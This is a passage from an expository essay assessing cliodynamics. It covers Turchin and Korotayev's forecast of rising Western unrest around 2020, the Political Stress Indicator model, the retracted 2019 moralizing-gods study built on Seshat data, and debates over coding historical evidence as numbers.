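Having only one case does not always rule out a law. Astronomers study one universe, but they explain its history with physical laws that others have tested in laboratories. Growth models could gain support in the same way, through separate tests of how income affects births and how the number of researchers affects invention. But both relationships have changed, and a curve fitted to earlier centuries assumes that they stayed the same.

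Although one case cannot establish a law, it can refute one, and the fall in the population growth rate since the 1960s is enough to refute the law that world population grows hyperbolically.

### The forecast for 2020

In 2010, Turchin wrote in *Nature* that the next decade would probably bring "growing instability" to the United States and western Europe. This was a prediction about the future, so it avoided the circularity of some tests on the past. Turchin and Korotayev describe the model behind it. Its result is a Political Stress Indicator, which they calculate by multiplying three numbers:

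| Part of the indicator | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential | GDP per person divided by the average wage; the share of people living in cities; the share aged 20–29 |
| Elite mobilisation potential | GDP per person divided by average elite income; the number of elite members per government post |
| State fiscal distress | National debt as a share of GDP; the share of people who distrust the government |

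The quantities within each part are also multiplied together, so stress is highest when wages are low for a rich country, many educated people compete for few positions, and a heavily indebted government has lost public trust.

Two further equations determine the size and income of the elite. Let w be the average wage divided by GDP per person, e the elite's share of the population, and λ (lambda) the share of people who work. Then

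de/dt = μ₀(w₀ − w)/w

elite income relative to GDP per person = (1 − λw)/e

The constant μ₀ sets how quickly people move into the elite, and w₀ is the wage level at which the elite's share stays constant. When wages fall below that level, the elite grows. The second equation divides what workers do not receive among the elite's members.

Stress can build up slowly. For example, if half of the population works and the average wage falls from 100 to 80 per cent of GDP per person, the wage term rises by 25 per cent. The indicator rises by only about 4 per cent, because elite incomes also rise, which reduces competition among the elite. If the elite's share of the population then grows by half, the indicator more than doubles, because more people share the income and compete for each post. The model can thus predict growing unrest while unrest is still falling.

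Turchin and Korotayev assessed the forecast by counting riots and anti-government demonstrations of more than about a hundred people, using an international archive with data up to 2018. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots. Britain followed a similar pattern, and unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain. They concluded that the forecast was accurate. They finished the analysis in January 2020, before the pandemic and the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Turchin released the data and code so others can repeat the calculation.

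The forecast deserves some credit because it went against the recent trend, and simply extending that trend would have given the wrong answer. Violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and the psychologist Steven Pinker was about to publish a well-known book on the decline of violence.

But the prediction was also vague. "Growing instability" could mean more demonstrations, more political murders or a civil war, and the prediction didn't specify how much instability had to grow. In 2020, when they could already see what had happened, Turchin and Korotayev chose riots and demonstrations as their measures. They had a good reason to leave out revolutions and government purges, which are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend. But an increase in peaceful protest only modestly supports a theory developed to explain revolutions and civil wars.

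The forecast specified only a direction, so its success is limited evidence for the theory. If unrest had an even chance of rising anyway, a correct prediction can at most double the odds in the theory's favour. That limit is higher if one expected the decline to continue, and lower if one thought such a quiet period was unlikely to last. The tenfold increase is more impressive than a small one, but the forecast did not specify its size.

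Hindsight may have affected the model as well as the choice of events. Turchin published the model's details in 2013, with values calculated through 2011 and projected only for 2012–2020. The corresponding British study came out in 2017, when most of the decade was over. Turchin and Korotayev compared their archive with an independent database of American violence, but that comparison ends in 2010, so it cannot confirm the later increase.

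The success also does not distinguish between two explanations that Turchin has proposed. He had found a different cycle of about 50 years in American unrest, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which would put the next peak around 2020 without any calculation of wages, elites or debt. Rises in unrest in several Western countries at once are not independent confirmations either, because protests spread across borders and the countries share economic shocks. Turchin and Korotayev make a similar point about modern cases in general.

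Supporters now treat the forecast as an established success. Orlandi and Turchin (2025) cite it in *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan* as a reason to apply the same theory to Japan, in a study that extends to 2050. A new forecast would be a stronger test if the forecasters stated in advance which events they would count and how large an increase they expected.

### Moralizing gods and missing data

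Another prominent test of cliodynamics went wrong because of missing data. Some psychologists had proposed that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped large societies develop by making people more willing to cooperate with strangers. *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) tested this idea with Seshat, Turchin's historical database. It reported that such gods usually appeared only after a society had grown to more than about a million people. If so, the belief could not have caused the earlier growth.

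Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that Seshat listed belief in moralizing gods as unknown or suspected unknown in 490 of the 801 observations, or 61 per cent. The computer code for the *Nature* article changed all of these entries to "absent", and the article didn't mention the change. Of the twelve regions in the main comparison, only the Middle Yellow River valley in China had a known absence of moralizing gods before they first appeared.

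The missing entries mostly came from small societies without writing, so treating them as absences made moralizing gods appear too late. In Hawai'i, their first recorded appearance coincided with the arrival of Europeans who could write the beliefs down, although other evidence suggests that Hawaiians already held them. In several other regions, conquerors or missionaries brought both written records and the recorded belief. Seshat also assigned the size of a conquering empire to the places it conquered, so in the data the populations of three regions rose from a few thousand to 18–22 million within a century, just before moralizing gods appeared.

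The original analysis found that complexity grew faster in the seven centuries before the gods' first appearance than in the seven centuries after. When Beheim and colleagues moved each first appearance back by one century, the smallest interval in the data, complexity grew faster afterwards. In a separate analysis that used only the known entries, they estimated that the belief had probably emerged 600 to 1,400 years before its first record. These results show that the data could not support the confident claim in the original article's title. They do not prove that gods helped societies grow, since the estimate also has to extend a pattern into periods without evidence.

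According to Retraction Watch, Beheim's group posted its critique in May 2019, *Nature* accepted it in February 2021, and Whitehouse and his colleagues retracted their article that July. They accepted that they should have labelled the entries as absent or inferred absent in the database, with reasons, instead of converting unknowns to zeros during the analysis. They still believed their conclusion was right. Beheim said he objected less to the conclusion than to the failure to disclose how much data was missing.

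The team then reviewed the entries, added new variables and repeated the analysis. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, the corrected version of the article, reports that the main findings did not change significantly. The new analysis suggests that warfare and productive farming drove both social complexity and belief in supernatural punishment, so the two would rise together without either causing the other.

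Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2022), in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, argue that the question remains unresolved. According to a reply by Turchin and colleagues, these critics claimed that most of Seshat's missing values had been replaced with inferred absences that had no basis in the evidence. Turchin and colleagues cite 210 pages of historical summaries and 219 pages of tables as justification for the entries. For example, they infer that morality was not the main concern of religion in the Paris Basin before Christianity, because it was not the main concern of any known polytheistic religion in pre-Christian Europe. For the Mande people of West Africa, they leave the answer as unknown.

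This is an improvement because readers can now dispute each inference. But the Paris Basin entry still depends on evidence from other places and later times, so it is less certain than an observation. The result also depends on what counts as a moralizing religion. Among older, mostly local religions, the project's experts found no supernatural punishment of moral wrongs in nine, limited punishment in sixteen and a high degree in two, and could not decide about four. The belief is common in such religions if limited punishment counts, but it is rare and comes later if morality has to be the main concern. The new entries for Hawai'i record some punishment of this kind from 1000 CE, long before European contact, as the critics had said.

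### Turning history into numbers

The retraction strengthened a wider complaint that databases such as Seshat force uncertain evidence into simple categories. In 2020, Slingerland and colleagues had criticised the project's coding in *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)* and found it unclear how much expert historians had contributed. They warned that the project could permanently alienate the historians it needed. In *Some Remarks on Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, the Egyptologist Franziska Naether made related criticisms of the Egyptian and Roman entries and warned of careless historical work in studies based on large datasets.

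The Seshat team replied in *A new era in the study of global history is born* that Slingerland's group had misunderstood or misrepresented the work of Seshat's research assistants and experts. Slingerland and his co-authors belong to a competing project, the Database of Religious History, so both sides have a stake in the dispute. In a later reply, *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward*, Larson, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) deny that their methods reduce religion or social complexity in the way critics suppose.

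Checking such work requires both historical and statistical knowledge, which few people have. Alan Strathern, a historian who commented on the new analysis, wrote that he was "unable to interrogate the core methodology". Armin Geertz, a scholar of religion, was also frustrated by mathematical arguments he could not follow. Turchin and colleagues reply that historians and data scientists must work in teams and trust one another's judgement. Trust is not enough, because the 2019 article's many expert co-authors and its peer reviewers missed an error that outsiders were able to find because the team had published its data and code.

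Quantification also helps guard against selective evidence, an advantage its critics sometimes overlook. A historian who argues from chosen examples can always find some that fit, and readers cannot tell how many do not. Building a database requires researchers to include the awkward cases and apply the same definition to every case. Whether the resulting numbers mean anything depends on what is being measured. A state's population has a true value even if nobody knows it exactly, whereas scoring the importance of morality in a religion requires judgement, and two experts may reasonably give different scores.

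The sociologist Dingxin Zhao raised a different objection in 2006. He wrote that most historians believe the importance of any mechanism changes over time, and that no timeless structure joins all such mechanisms into one system. Turchin and Korotayev partly agree, saying that each country needs a model suited to its institutions. But a model is easier to fit if researchers may adjust it for every country, so the theory remains testable only if some part of it stays the same. For structural-demographic theory, that part is the claim that competition within the elite is the most important cause of breakdown.

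### Which objections apply to the whole field

Missing evidence and disputed categories affect all of cliodynamics. Recording a belief as absent because no evidence of it survives is the same kind of mistake as filling a gap in population figures with a smooth curve, then using those figures to show that growth was smooth. The best protection is to publish the uncertainty in the original data and test whether the result holds under other reasonable ways of filling the gaps. Choosing a measure after the event is also a general problem, whether researchers are counting riots or deciding which inventions are milestones.

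Zhao's objection applies to the whole field in principle, but researchers can test it where they have many cases. They can estimate a model from some states and test it on others, or from one century and test it on the next. If the model fails, they learn where the mechanism changes. Popper's argument about future knowledge applies only to forecasts, including those of political unrest, and not to tests of a theory on the past.

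The lack of comparable cases is a special problem for singularity dates. If stress rose in Japan without leading to unrest, researchers could compare Japan with the United States to look for the cause. They cannot do the same for world population after 1970, because there is no other world whose population stayed on the hyperbola.
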